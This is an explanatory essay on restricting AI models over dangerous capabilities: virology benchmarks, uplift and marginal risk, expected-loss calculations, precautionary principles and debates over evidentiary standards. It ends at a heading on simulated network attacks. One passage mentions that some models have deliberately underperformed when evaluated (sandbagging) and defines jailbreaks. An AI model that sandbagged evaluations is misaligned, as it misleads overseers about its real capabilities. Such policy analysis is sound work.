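# Restricting AI systems for dangerous capabilities when the route to real-world harm is unproven

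## What a dangerous-capability test measures and what it leaves open

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, or can help a person do it. Most evaluations concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or a system's ability to operate outside its developers' control. AI companies run them on their most capable models before release, and governments have begun to ask for access so that they can run their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that both rely partly on the results when deciding whether the public gets the full model, a model that refuses certain requests, a model for approved customers only, or no model at all.

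Testers measure dangerous capabilities on a screen or in a laboratory, under conditions they choose, but real-world harm would happen elsewhere and only if many other things also went wrong. On at least one test of expert virology questions, some models already outscore virologists. Suppose nobody has fallen ill because of such a model. Whether its developer or a government should restrict it depends on what the virology score is evidence of.

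### From hazard to harm

The virology model is a *hazard*, something with the potential to cause harm. *Risk* combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. This is the standard engineering definition, and it appears in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI. The EU's AI Act has nearly the same wording, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). The probability of a harm depends on who has the model, what else they have, and who could stop them, so nobody can determine it from the model alone. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) accordingly splits risk into hazard, exposure (what the hazard might affect), vulnerability (how susceptible those people or things are) and response. Although the hazard is the same, the virology model poses less risk in a country where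 DNA suppliers check their orders and hospitals spot outbreaks early than in one where neither happens.

The *pathway to harm* is the sequence of steps by which a capability would lead to actual damage. With the virology model, for example, someone who wants to start an epidemic might get access to the model, ask the right questions and understand the answers. They would then have to obtain a pathogen, or the DNA to build one, grow it, keep it alive and release it, and public-health defences would have to fail to contain it. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call mapping these steps scenario building, and argue that it has to be combined with an estimate of how likely and how harmful each scenario is. They describe capability scores as "input parameters to a risk model, not the output".

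A virology test covers a small part of this pathway. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the questions its model answered concern laboratory methods and troubleshooting and leave out explicitly hazardous material, so the result measures relevant knowledge rather than "end-to-end biological misuse capability".

Invented numbers can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose there is one serious attempt a year, and the attacker has a 10% chance of mastering the know-how, a 10% chance of getting the materials, a 10% chance of producing and releasing the pathogen, and a 50% chance that defences fail. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.05% a year, or once in 2,000 years. If the model raises the know-how figure to 40%, the total rises to 0.2%, or once in 500 years. But if the attackers are trained virologists whose know-how figure is already 90%, even a perfect model raises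 the total only from 0.45% to 0.5%. And if materials are a hundred times harder to get than assumed, every total is a hundred times smaller, whatever the test score. The calculation also assumes that the model affects only one step, which may well be false, since a model that teaches someone laboratory technique may also help them find a supplier. Touzet and colleagues criticise published estimates for tending to overlook such dependencies.

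*Uplift* is how much better people perform a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with the model than without it. *Marginal risk* is the risk the model adds beyond what existing tools create. In the example, uplift is the jump from 10% to 40%, and marginal risk is the extra 0.15 percentage points a year, combined with the severity of an epidemic. Uplift can therefore be large while marginal risk is small, if another step stops nearly everyone. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has analysts first estimate the baseline from historical frequencies and past cases without any language model, then add the model to the scenario.

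The choice of baseline can decide the answer. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) offers a six-part framework for models that anyone can download: the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence that the model adds to the risk, how easily defenders could adapt, and the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. On this approach, a model that recites accurate facts about dangerous pathogens adds little if Wikipedia has the same facts. But one can also compare a model with other AI models, and then the virology model may look harmless simply because a rival's is nearly as good. A regulator who reasons this way could approve ten models in a row, each slightly more helpful than the last, while the risk relative to a world without any of them grows large. (The framework also has admitted limits: it does not weigh the benefits of a release, and it cannot cover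 threats that nobody has thought of.)

### The usual workflow and its assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the routine behind most developers' safety plans. Evaluators name a threat, design safe stand-in tasks for it, and try to make the model perform them. If the model succeeds, they take an action such as holding back the release. If the model fails, they infer that it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to deploy, though each step of this routine rests on an assumption.

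Naming the threat assumes that the evaluators have thought of every threat that matters. For the virology model, they might design the whole test around a novice trying to grow a known virus. But Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether AI mainly enables novices or makes experts more efficient, and a test for one group can miss the other. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could perhaps justify their list of threats for misuse, if they can find every route to harm that a malicious person would find. This is hard when the malicious actor is a well-resourced state. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about AI systems that act on their own, because such a system might find routes that humans do not.

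Evaluators use stand-ins because the real task is often illegal or dangerous. A study in which volunteers tried to make a pathogen could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, and publishing it might spread dangerous knowledge. Researchers therefore often measure how much a model helps with similar but harmless procedures, such as growing low-risk bacteria. They assume that performance on the stand-in predicts performance on the real task, but clearing a model and restricting one depend on different versions of that assumption. Clearing a model that fails requires that success at the stand-in be *necessary* for the dangerous task; if there is another way to make the weapon, the failure proves little. Barnett and Thiergart examine this claim. Restricting a model that passes requires that success be *sufficient*, or at least strong evidence of the dangerous ability,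 which is often harder to establish. For example, skill at troubleshooting a virus culture on paper may well be necessary for growing a dangerous virus, but it is not sufficient for making a weapon. A virology test could therefore be useful for clearing weak models but poor at showing that strong ones are dangerous.

A capability test assumes that evaluators got as much out of the model as others could later, but they may not have. Better prompts, extra software that lets the model use tools, and further training can all raise performance after the official test. In experiments, some models have also performed below their ability when evaluated, which researchers call sandbagging. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators an advantage over the public, such as a version of the model without safety training. Even so, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) concede in *Singapore Consensus*,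 a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Tests can also overstate what most people would get from a model. Evaluators who test it without its safeguards see what it can do, but ordinary users meet refusals and filters unless they find a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards.

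A policy or law can require safeguards or restrictions once an AI system reaches a set level of capability, called a *capability threshold*. This threshold is assumed to mark the point where risk becomes unacceptable, so it is used in place of a *risk threshold*, a level of probability and severity that is intolerable. Equating the two requires numbers, which can be missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company framework for describing severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, without attaching a probability to any specific risk. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the threshold is strict or lax. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is also no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

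Developers also test for signs that a dangerous capability is coming, since some models might be unsafe even to create (thieves could steal them, for instance). Evaluators look for precursors, abilities that should appear before the dangerous one, and the developer stops when one appears. This adds the assumption that the precursor comes first, and early enough to be caught. Barnett and Thiergart do not think anyone can currently justify that assumption. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend all such assumptions, and to halt development where the defence is inadequate, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. But weak assumptions can also undermine the case that a model is dangerous, so one can agree that the assumptions are poorly supported and still oppose the proposal.

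### What "unestablished" can mean

When people call the pathway from a capability to real harm "unestablished", they may have any of three situations in mind.

Sometimes no one has run a trial to see whether people with the virology model get further in a laboratory than people without it, perhaps because such trials are expensive and legally awkward. The lack of evidence is then almost no reason to believe either that the model helps or that it doesn't, and the obvious response is to run the trial. A temporary restriction can make sense in the meantime, but its terms should depend on the result, because a developer has little reason to pay for a trial if no finding could lift the restriction.

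Other trials have found no clear effect. How reassuring that is depends on how small an effect the trial could detect. Suppose 4 of 20 people complete the task with the model and 2 of 20 complete it without (the numbers are again invented). The success rate has doubled, but chance could easily produce that gap, so the trial cannot show whether the model is harmless or seriously helpful. A bigger trial is needed. If instead 200 of 2,000 people succeeded in each group, that would be real evidence against a large uplift, at least for that model, that task and people like the participants. It would be a reason to loosen a restriction or not to impose one, though the evidence would soon be out of date as new models replaced the one tested.

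Sometimes the pathway to harm is plausible, and tests may even support several of its steps, but no harm has occurred yet. More testing may not settle much in this case, because the missing observation is the catastrophe itself. A clean record is useful evidence about harms that would happen often. If a model really made email fraud much easier, a year without any rise in fraud would count heavily against the worry. But a clean record is almost no evidence about rare disasters, since an event with a 1% chance each year has a 97% chance of not occurring in three consecutive years. One can still watch for partial progress along the pathway, strengthen the defences, and weigh the drawbacks of a restriction against the expected harm, though the right rule for that weighing is disputed.

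Company announcements do not always make clear which situation applies. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues put it, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company could say this if it had run no adequate trial, if it had run a small one with unclear results, or if its model had passed every stand-in task.

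### The range of restrictions

Restriction is also a matter of degree. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, proposed a range of measures for models already in use. As *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarises it, the range includes limits on who may use a model, how often, with which features and for what purpose, and goes up to shutting the model down. With a reporting duty at the mild end and a halt to training at the other, the order is roughly this:

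| Restriction | What it would mean for the virology model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | The developer discloses test results and incidents; users keep full access | Paperwork, and some loss of commercial secrecy |
| Blocked requests | Filters refuse questions about certain pathogens and methods | Legitimate researchers meet refusals too |
| Vetted access | Only screened users, such as known laboratories, get the full virology answers | Delay, and exclusion of people without an institution behind them |
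| Withdrawal | Nobody outside the company can use the model | Loss of every other use, including those unrelated to biology |
| Halt to training | The developer stops building the model or its successor | Loss of benefits that nobody has yet been able to measure |

A reporting duty limits the developer more than the model, but it can produce evidence for later justifying or dropping the other measures. The order of the measures is not strict, since a crude filter that blocks all of biology may hurt more people than a quick check of credentials. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. Some options are then no longer available, so the main decision about such a model comes before release.

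Some of the cheaper ways to interrupt a pathway may lie outside the AI system. Bengio and colleagues include screening DNA orders among the mitigations for biological risk. With the invented numbers above, cutting the chance of getting materials tenfold would more than cancel the model's fourfold increase in know-how.

### Two separate questions

A government deciding whether to restrict the virology model must ask whether anyone has shown that the model causes harm or will cause it. The answer depends partly on the *evidentiary standard*, which is how strong the proof must be before an authority may act. The government must also decide what is best to do while nobody has shown this. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Song and colleagues add that waiting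 may even make mitigation impossible.

A test that fails to show a model is dangerous doesn't settle whether a government should restrict it. A virology score might fall far short of proof and still be a good reason to add a filter, which is cheap and easy to reverse, but a poor reason to halt training. The safeguards of 2025 were *precautionary restrictions*, which developers imposed because they could not rule out a danger, though they did not claim to have shown one. Proof of harm doesn't settle the choice either, because the harm might be minor and a restriction might do more harm than it prevents.

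## Arguments about how much evidence a restriction needs

Suppose officials believe there is a 2% chance that someone will use the virology model to start an epidemic in the coming year. If the law lets them restrict a model only when harm is more likely than not, the usual standard in a civil lawsuit, they cannot act. If they may instead compare the expected harms and benefits of each option, including doing nothing, a modest restriction could be clearly justified on the same evidence. This second approach, decision-making under uncertainty, uses whatever probability the evidence supports, so officials do not have to show that harm is probable enough to meet an evidentiary standard.

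### The expected-loss rule

The simplest way to compare the options is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size. On this rule, a restriction is worth imposing if

p × r × H > C

Here p is the probability of the harm over the period the restriction would last, r is the share of the harm that the restriction prevents, H is the size of the harm, and C is the cost of the restriction, including the benefits that users lose. The left-hand side is the loss that the restriction avoids on average.

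In an example with invented numbers, an epidemic would do $100 billion of damage. The developer could add safeguards, such as filters and checks on users, which cost $0.2 billion and prevent half the harm. They pay off if p, the probability of the epidemic without restrictions, is above 0.2 / (0.5 × 100), or 0.4%. Withdrawing the model costs $5 billion and prevents only 60% of the harm, because some attackers would turn to a rival's model. Withdrawal pays off if p is above 5 / (0.6 × 100), or 8.3%.

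The 8.3% figure compares withdrawal with doing nothing, but the developer could have added the safeguards instead. Compared with the safeguards, withdrawal costs another $4.8 billion and prevents only another 10% of the harm, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 48%. The table shows the total expected cost of each option in billions of dollars, including the cost of the restriction and of the harm it doesn't prevent.

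| Probability of the epidemic | No restriction | Safeguards | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.25 | 5.04 |
| 2% | 2 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 5.2 | 9 |
| 60% | 60 | 30.2 | 29 |

At 10%, a government that considered only withdrawal would go ahead with it, and would spend $3.8 billion more than it needed to.

Marginal risk affects the rule mostly through r, the share of the harm that a restriction prevents. If attackers could easily switch to an equally good model, withdrawing this one might prevent only 5% of the harm, and withdrawal would then break even only if the epidemic were certain. Easy switching would also weaken the case for safeguards, because an attacker blocked by a filter could use the other model instead.

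The rule doesn't set a monetary value for a death, so someone has to choose one before H can be a sum of money. It also treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion, though many people would pay extra to avoid the gamble. Finally, it ignores that a filter burdens researchers and the developer, while the epidemic could hit anyone.

### How the cost of errors sets the standard

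Dividing both sides of the rule by r × H gives p > C / (r × H). This is a kind of evidentiary standard, but how much evidence it requires depends on the restriction being considered. In the example, p must exceed 0.4% to justify safeguards and 48% to justify going on to withdrawal.

Philosophers of science reached a similar conclusion about research in general through the argument from inductive risk. Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that several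 philosophers in the 1950s and 1960s found that values could not be completely excluded even from weighing evidence.

In an earlier paper, from 2000, Douglas extended the argument to choices that scientists make long before they accept a conclusion. Pathologists who studied whether dioxin causes cancer in rats disagreed about which slides of liver tissue showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours risks overstating dioxin's danger, and leaving them out risks understating it. People who test AI systems face a similar choice. If the virology model gives a half-right answer about why a cell culture died, a generous score makes an unnecessary restriction more likely, while a strict score makes a missed danger more likely.

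One reply is that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let officials decide what to do with it. Rudner anticipated this and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, which also requires judging whether the evidence suffices. He seems right, but this division of labour is still useful, because an evaluator who publishes scores, scoring rules and error ranges leaves officials more room to apply their own values than one who announces only that a model passed. A developer that announces it could not rule out a danger has already chosen how improbable the danger would have to be to count as ruled out, and outsiders need to know that figure.

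Still, a fixed standard lets companies predict what officials will do, and makes it harder for officials to pick a convenient p to justify a restriction they already wanted. A sensible compromise might be to fix several standards in advance, with a low one for filters and a much higher one for withdrawal.

### Precautionary principles

Precautionary principles are meant for situations in which no one trusts the probability estimates. The weak version, found in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, holds that where a threat is serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is hard to disagree with, and it fits the expected-loss rule, which doesn't require certainty either. But it only rules out one bad reason for inaction, and leaves open how much evidence is enough and which measures are cost-effective.

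The strong version forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until its proponents show that it is safe. The developer of the virology model would have to keep it from the public until it had shown that nobody could use it to start an epidemic. (Courts and legislatures have their own versions of precaution, which need not match either of these.)

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution. Withholding the virology model might delay a vaccine that would have shortened a natural epidemic, and people might die as a result. If a possible catastrophe is enough to prohibit an action, the principle prohibits both releasing the model and withholding it. Sunstein thought that people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. In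 this case, people can picture an engineered virus more easily than a delayed vaccine.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), by limiting when the precautionary principle applies. Gardiner borrowed three conditions from John Rawls for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The people deciding must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and face possible outcomes they cannot accept if they choose any other option. Gardiner added that these outcomes must be realistic, so a merely imagined disaster does not count.

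Gardiner's conditions answer Sunstein's objection in some cases. A narrow filter on the virology model plausibly meets them, because users give up little and the worst outcome without the filter could be a pandemic. A halt to training probably does not, because many people care a great deal about the medicines and income they might lose, and some of those losses could also be unacceptable. Whether a restriction meets the conditions is still open to dispute, because officials usually have imperfect information about probabilities and need evidence about the pathway to harm to show that an outcome is realistic. Gardiner's version therefore reduces the evidence a restriction needs, but still requires some.

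### Waiting to learn

Officials can usually revisit a decision about whether to restrict a system after gathering more evidence, but a study is worth paying for only if its results could change that decision. Suppose the 10% probability in the table is an average of two cases. In the mild case, which has a nine-in-ten chance of being true, the probability of the epidemic is only 1%. In the dangerous case, which has a one-in-ten chance, it is 91%. Without more evidence, the best option is safeguards, at an expected cost of $5.2 billion. A study that showed for certain which case is true would let officials keep the safeguards in the mild case and withdraw the model in the dangerous one, lowering the expected cost to about $4.8 billion. The study is therefore worth up to $430 million, provided it finishes before the epidemic starts.

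Learning matters more when one of the options is irreversible. A company can remove a filter next month, but it cannot take back model weights that thousands of people have copied. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock base their advice to governments on a related argument, that anyone who thinks AI could transform society should want governments to keep as many regulatory options open as possible, even while it is unclear which ones they will need.

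Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modeled the economic case for waiting in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector can move from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses, and if a disaster comes, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. A sector should switch once the extra output exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster that year, times the chance of being stuck, times the lasting damage to a stuck sector.

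In their numerical example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous has fallen to about 8%. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, switching then raises a sector's output by about 13%. The least dangerous sector should switch, because its expected loss is about 11% of the old output, while the most dangerous should wait, because its expected loss is about 78%. Adoption across the whole economy takes about 40 years.

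In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption takes longer, almost 60 years, if the technology improves 1.8 points faster. One reason is that they assume a more capable technology does proportionally more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total value, so a short delay loses relatively little. They also find that private firms adopt too quickly because firms bear only part of the damage.

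Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the parameters behind these durations are very uncertain, so the durations shouldn't be taken as forecasts. They also stress that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse. The model assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a two-period model in which the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so wider use makes discovery more likely. If society can reverse the adoption, it may be worth using AI widely even when the immediate expected result is a loss, because everyone can stop if the harm appears and continue with confidence if it does not.

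In an invented example, full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, the damage is 4 if AI turns out to be harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. At a 30% chance of harm, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 minus 30% of 4). But there is a 70% chance of a safe benefit in the second period, worth 0.63 today, so the trial is worth 0.43 overall. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period.

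| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | About 69% |
| 26% | None | Full | About 47% |
| 30% | None | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

When adoption is irreversible, learning about the harm makes an optimist more careful and can make a mild pessimist more willing to adopt. Gans also considers "lab learning", in which tests reveal the harm without anyone using the technology. In that case, learning never speeds up adoption, and it slows an optimist down if adoption is irreversible, much as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

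The two models differ mainly in where knowledge of the harm comes from, and for AI that source varies by harm. Use would soon reveal a rise in email fraud, but the first clear sign of harm from the virology model might be an epidemic. Gans writes mainly about job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, which are better suited to learning from use. Dangerous-capability evaluations are a form of lab learning, which Gans thinks works best when the process under study stays the same outside the lab, and less well when human behaviour matters.

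One option in between is a small-scale experiment, which Gans (2024) recommends over a pause in development in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*. For example, the developer could give the virology model to a few hundred known laboratories. The developer would learn a lot about benefits and mistakes but much less about misuse, because the vetting is designed to keep out people who would misuse the model. To learn about misuse, officials would still need laboratory trials, or attempts by trusted testers to get past the safeguards.

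### Calls for evidence, and their misuse

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities develop quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Bengio and colleagues think the dilemma is worst for risks from the most advanced systems, where the evidence may consist of modelling, theory and laboratory studies. They recommend no particular policy. The dilemma is more severe for measures that are more expensive and harder to undo.

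The argument became political in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from the most capable models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, noted that many people demanding evidence-based policy at the time already doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe.

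Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. They warned that laws passed without a clear understanding of the risk may do more harm than good. They also wanted more research on marginal risk, more transparency from developers, early-warning systems, and a blueprint that matches possible findings to policy responses. With such a blueprint, people who disagree about the probability of a disaster might still agree on how to respond to a particular test result. But the statement does not define "highly committal" or say how high the standard should be, and the practical disagreement is largely about those two things.

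Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a standard set too high makes it harder to obtain the evidence. Companies decide what to disclose about their own systems, some harms are difficult to measure, and the industry employs or funds many of the researchers. They also describe how tobacco and fossil-fuel interests used demands for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, who had been head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement had business affiliations that it did not list. (The statement later acknowledged unlisted affiliations in general terms.)

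The history is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that today's critics of AI regulation are wrong. Tobacco companies disputed evidence about people who were already ill and dying, and no comparable record exists for epidemics caused with the help of AI. The ozone layer is a closer comparison, which Casper and colleagues also use. Scientists predicted damage to it before anyone had detected any, and the prediction gave people a reason to look for it. Several signatories of the 2024 statement have since accepted that industries have used calls for evidence to justify inaction.

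Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. They argue against postponing process regulation for the same reason, because it costs less and produces the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

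The simple expected-loss rule undervalues reporting duties. A reporting duty may prevent no harm by itself, in which case r is zero and the duty fails the rule if it imposes any burden at all. The rule leaves out the value of information, which, as the calculation about the perfect study shows, can be worth gathering when it would change a later decision. This supports reporting duties in general but not every design, since a report that nobody reads cannot change a decision.

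People also disagree about what counts as evidence. Health policymakers usually rely on trials or observational data, while economic policymakers also accept theory and forecasts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is closer to the economic approach, and counts modelling, simulations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as evidence alongside observed harm. If only observed harm counted, no evidence could justify acting to prevent the first catastrophe of its kind.

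### Three positions on the burden of proof

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, says regulators should understand the marginal risk of AI before they depart from existing rules. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In passages from their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that Casper and colleagues quote and summarise, they argue that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past data to check them against, and that policymakers should avoid making commitments based on speculative figures. Both contributed to the marginal-risk framework for open models, and Narayanan signed the 2024 statement.

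Asking about marginal risk is reasonable, but requiring proof of it before taking any action is harder to defend. In the example, if the chance of an epidemic is 2%, the safeguards cost $0.2 billion and avoid an expected $1 billion of harm, but officials who waited for proof would go without them. Requiring proof also gives developers a reason not to run the trial that would settle the question. The requirement is much more plausible for withdrawing a system or halting training, because mistakenly imposing those restrictions is expensive.

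A more flexible position is to scale the restriction to the plausibility and severity of the hazard. No single source defends the whole position, but several support parts of it. Casper and colleagues would ask for less evidence for less burdensome rules. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on an unregulated market by letting low-damage sectors adopt a new technology freely while keeping it out of high-damage sectors until the risk has fallen. Even Bommasani and colleagues apply their high standard only to highly committal policies, which suggests a lower one for other policies. They therefore disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the argument about tobacco suggests.

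This position comes closest to the expected-loss rule, but plausibility alone cannot settle whether to restrict a system. A restriction that attackers can easily avoid wastes money, however plausible the hazard. A sliding scale also gives officials discretion, and twenty restrictions that each cost little may together cost a lot. Critics fear that reporting duties will lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that if they do, it will be because the reports persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence is supposed to work. That answer is fair for duties that produce informative reports, but it does not address rules that stay in place out of habit.

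The invented numbers also favor this position because they assume a cheap safeguard that prevents half the harm. If attackers could defeat the safeguard, the choice would be between withdrawal and doing nothing, and withdrawal would be worthwhile above 8.3%.

The strictest position is to restrict a system until someone shows that it is safe. In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Gans quotes the letter's call for protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". VoxEU's *How quickly should we adopt AI?* quotes another passage, in which the signatories wanted powerful systems to be developed only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable.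 These standards differ, because a risk can be manageable even when there is reasonable doubt about safety.

Operators in other industries have long been asked to argue that their systems are safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* traces the formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting, to the British nuclear industry in 1965. This puts the burden of proof on the party that knows most about the system and profits from it, and gives developers a reason to pay for missing trials. However, the paper faults current AI safety cases for relying too much on tests that found no problem just before release. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, and test flights without crashes are only one part of the case for them. If a safety case is done badly, it becomes a formality, and whatever the developer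 has built is approved.

How demanding this position is depends on what counts as safe. Nobody can show that a general-purpose model will never contribute to an epidemic, so requiring zero risk would keep every such model off the market. Requiring acceptable risk means somebody has to decide what is acceptable, which involves weighing the cost of restriction. If officials withdrew the virology model at a 2% probability because its safety remained unproven, the expected cost would be $5.8 billion, against $1.2 billion with safeguards. The strict position would look better if the harm were much larger or if safeguards could not reduce it.

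### Unknown probabilities and enormous harms

Critics of the expected-loss rule can object that p is often a guess and that a large enough H will justify any restriction. If the epidemic would do $100 trillion of damage instead of $100 billion, withdrawal is better than doing nothing once the epidemic's probability exceeds about 1 in 12,000, and it is worth adding to safeguards above about 1 in 2,000. Hardly anyone can tell a chance of 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 20,000 for an event that has never happened. Someone who wants a restriction could describe worse and worse disasters until the calculation favored it.

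Part of the answer is that officials seldom need an exact p. With the original figures, safeguards are the best of the three options anywhere between 0.4% and 48%. Experts who put the probability at 1% and experts who put it at 30% disagree enormously, and should still choose the same thing. Nor can officials escape the question by declining to estimate. If they accept the other figures and reject the safeguards in order to minimise expected cost, they are acting as if p were below 0.4%, and someone can ask them why. (Forecasts and risk models are attempts to narrow the range, with varying success.)

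This works less well when the plausible range crosses a threshold, or when people also dispute r and C. Officials could then choose a measure that works reasonably well across the range, or pay for research on the number that matters most. They might learn more by testing whether a filter stops trained attackers than by asking another panel to estimate the chance of an epidemic.

Sunstein's point applies again when H is enormous. A calculation that includes remote catastrophes that releasing a model might cause must also include those that restricting it might fail to prevent, such as a pandemic that a better model would have helped to stop. The two sides won't cancel out exactly, but leaving one out makes the calculation worthless. Gardiner's demand for realistic outcomes also helps, because a scenario's proponents can be asked to describe its steps and give evidence for the doubtful ones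 before it enters the calculation. The virology scenario could pass this test, but a story in which the model causes human extinction by unspecified means would not.

Some economists limit H. Acemoglu and Lensman report that in a 2023 model by Charles Jones, whether society should use a potentially deadly AI depends heavily on how risk-averse people are and on whether there is an upper limit to how much consumption can improve their lives. Choosing such a limit is a value judgement, and a low limit would make huge disasters count for little more than large ones. The choice seldom affects whether cheap and reversible safeguards are justified, but it can decide whether a tiny probability of an immense disaster justifies a halt to training. The rule provides no independent way to choose the limit.

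## What benchmarks and simulated tasks show

To use the expected-loss rule, officials need some idea of how likely a harm is, and their first evidence about a new model is usually a set of test scores. These scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers, and from simulations, in which a model must carry out a long job in an artificial setting. Models have done very well on a written virology test and in a mock attack on a company network, but the virology test leaves out far more of the pathway to harm than the mock attack does.

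### A written virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test asks about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which include images. In 2025 the test's creators reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, about twice the expert virologists' 22.1%.

Beam's developers tested this more recent model only on the 107 questions without images, on which experts score 21.1%. They count Beam among the best models on this part of the test but caution that the result doesn't apply to the full version, so it shouldn't be compared directly with o3's 43.8%. They also used the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. This benchmark is closer to the feared harm, but it is still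 a test of knowledge.

The experts got almost four in five questions wrong, yet they can work successfully with viruses, so the test measures only part of what makes them good at it. Doubling their score doesn't show that a model would do better than them in a laboratory, or that a beginner who followed its advice would make any progress.

Laboratory work also depends on materials, equipment and practical skill, which a written answer cannot supply. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, describes a 2026 case in which researchers tested AI designs in the laboratory. King and colleagues used models trained on genetic sequences to design thousands of genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. This was a real advance, but most of the designs chosen for testing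 failed, and the work took expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening. A benchmark that scored only the designs would not have measured the failure rate or the expertise and laboratory work required. This is one reason researchers also run trials comparing people who have AI help with people who don't.

### A simulated attack on a company network

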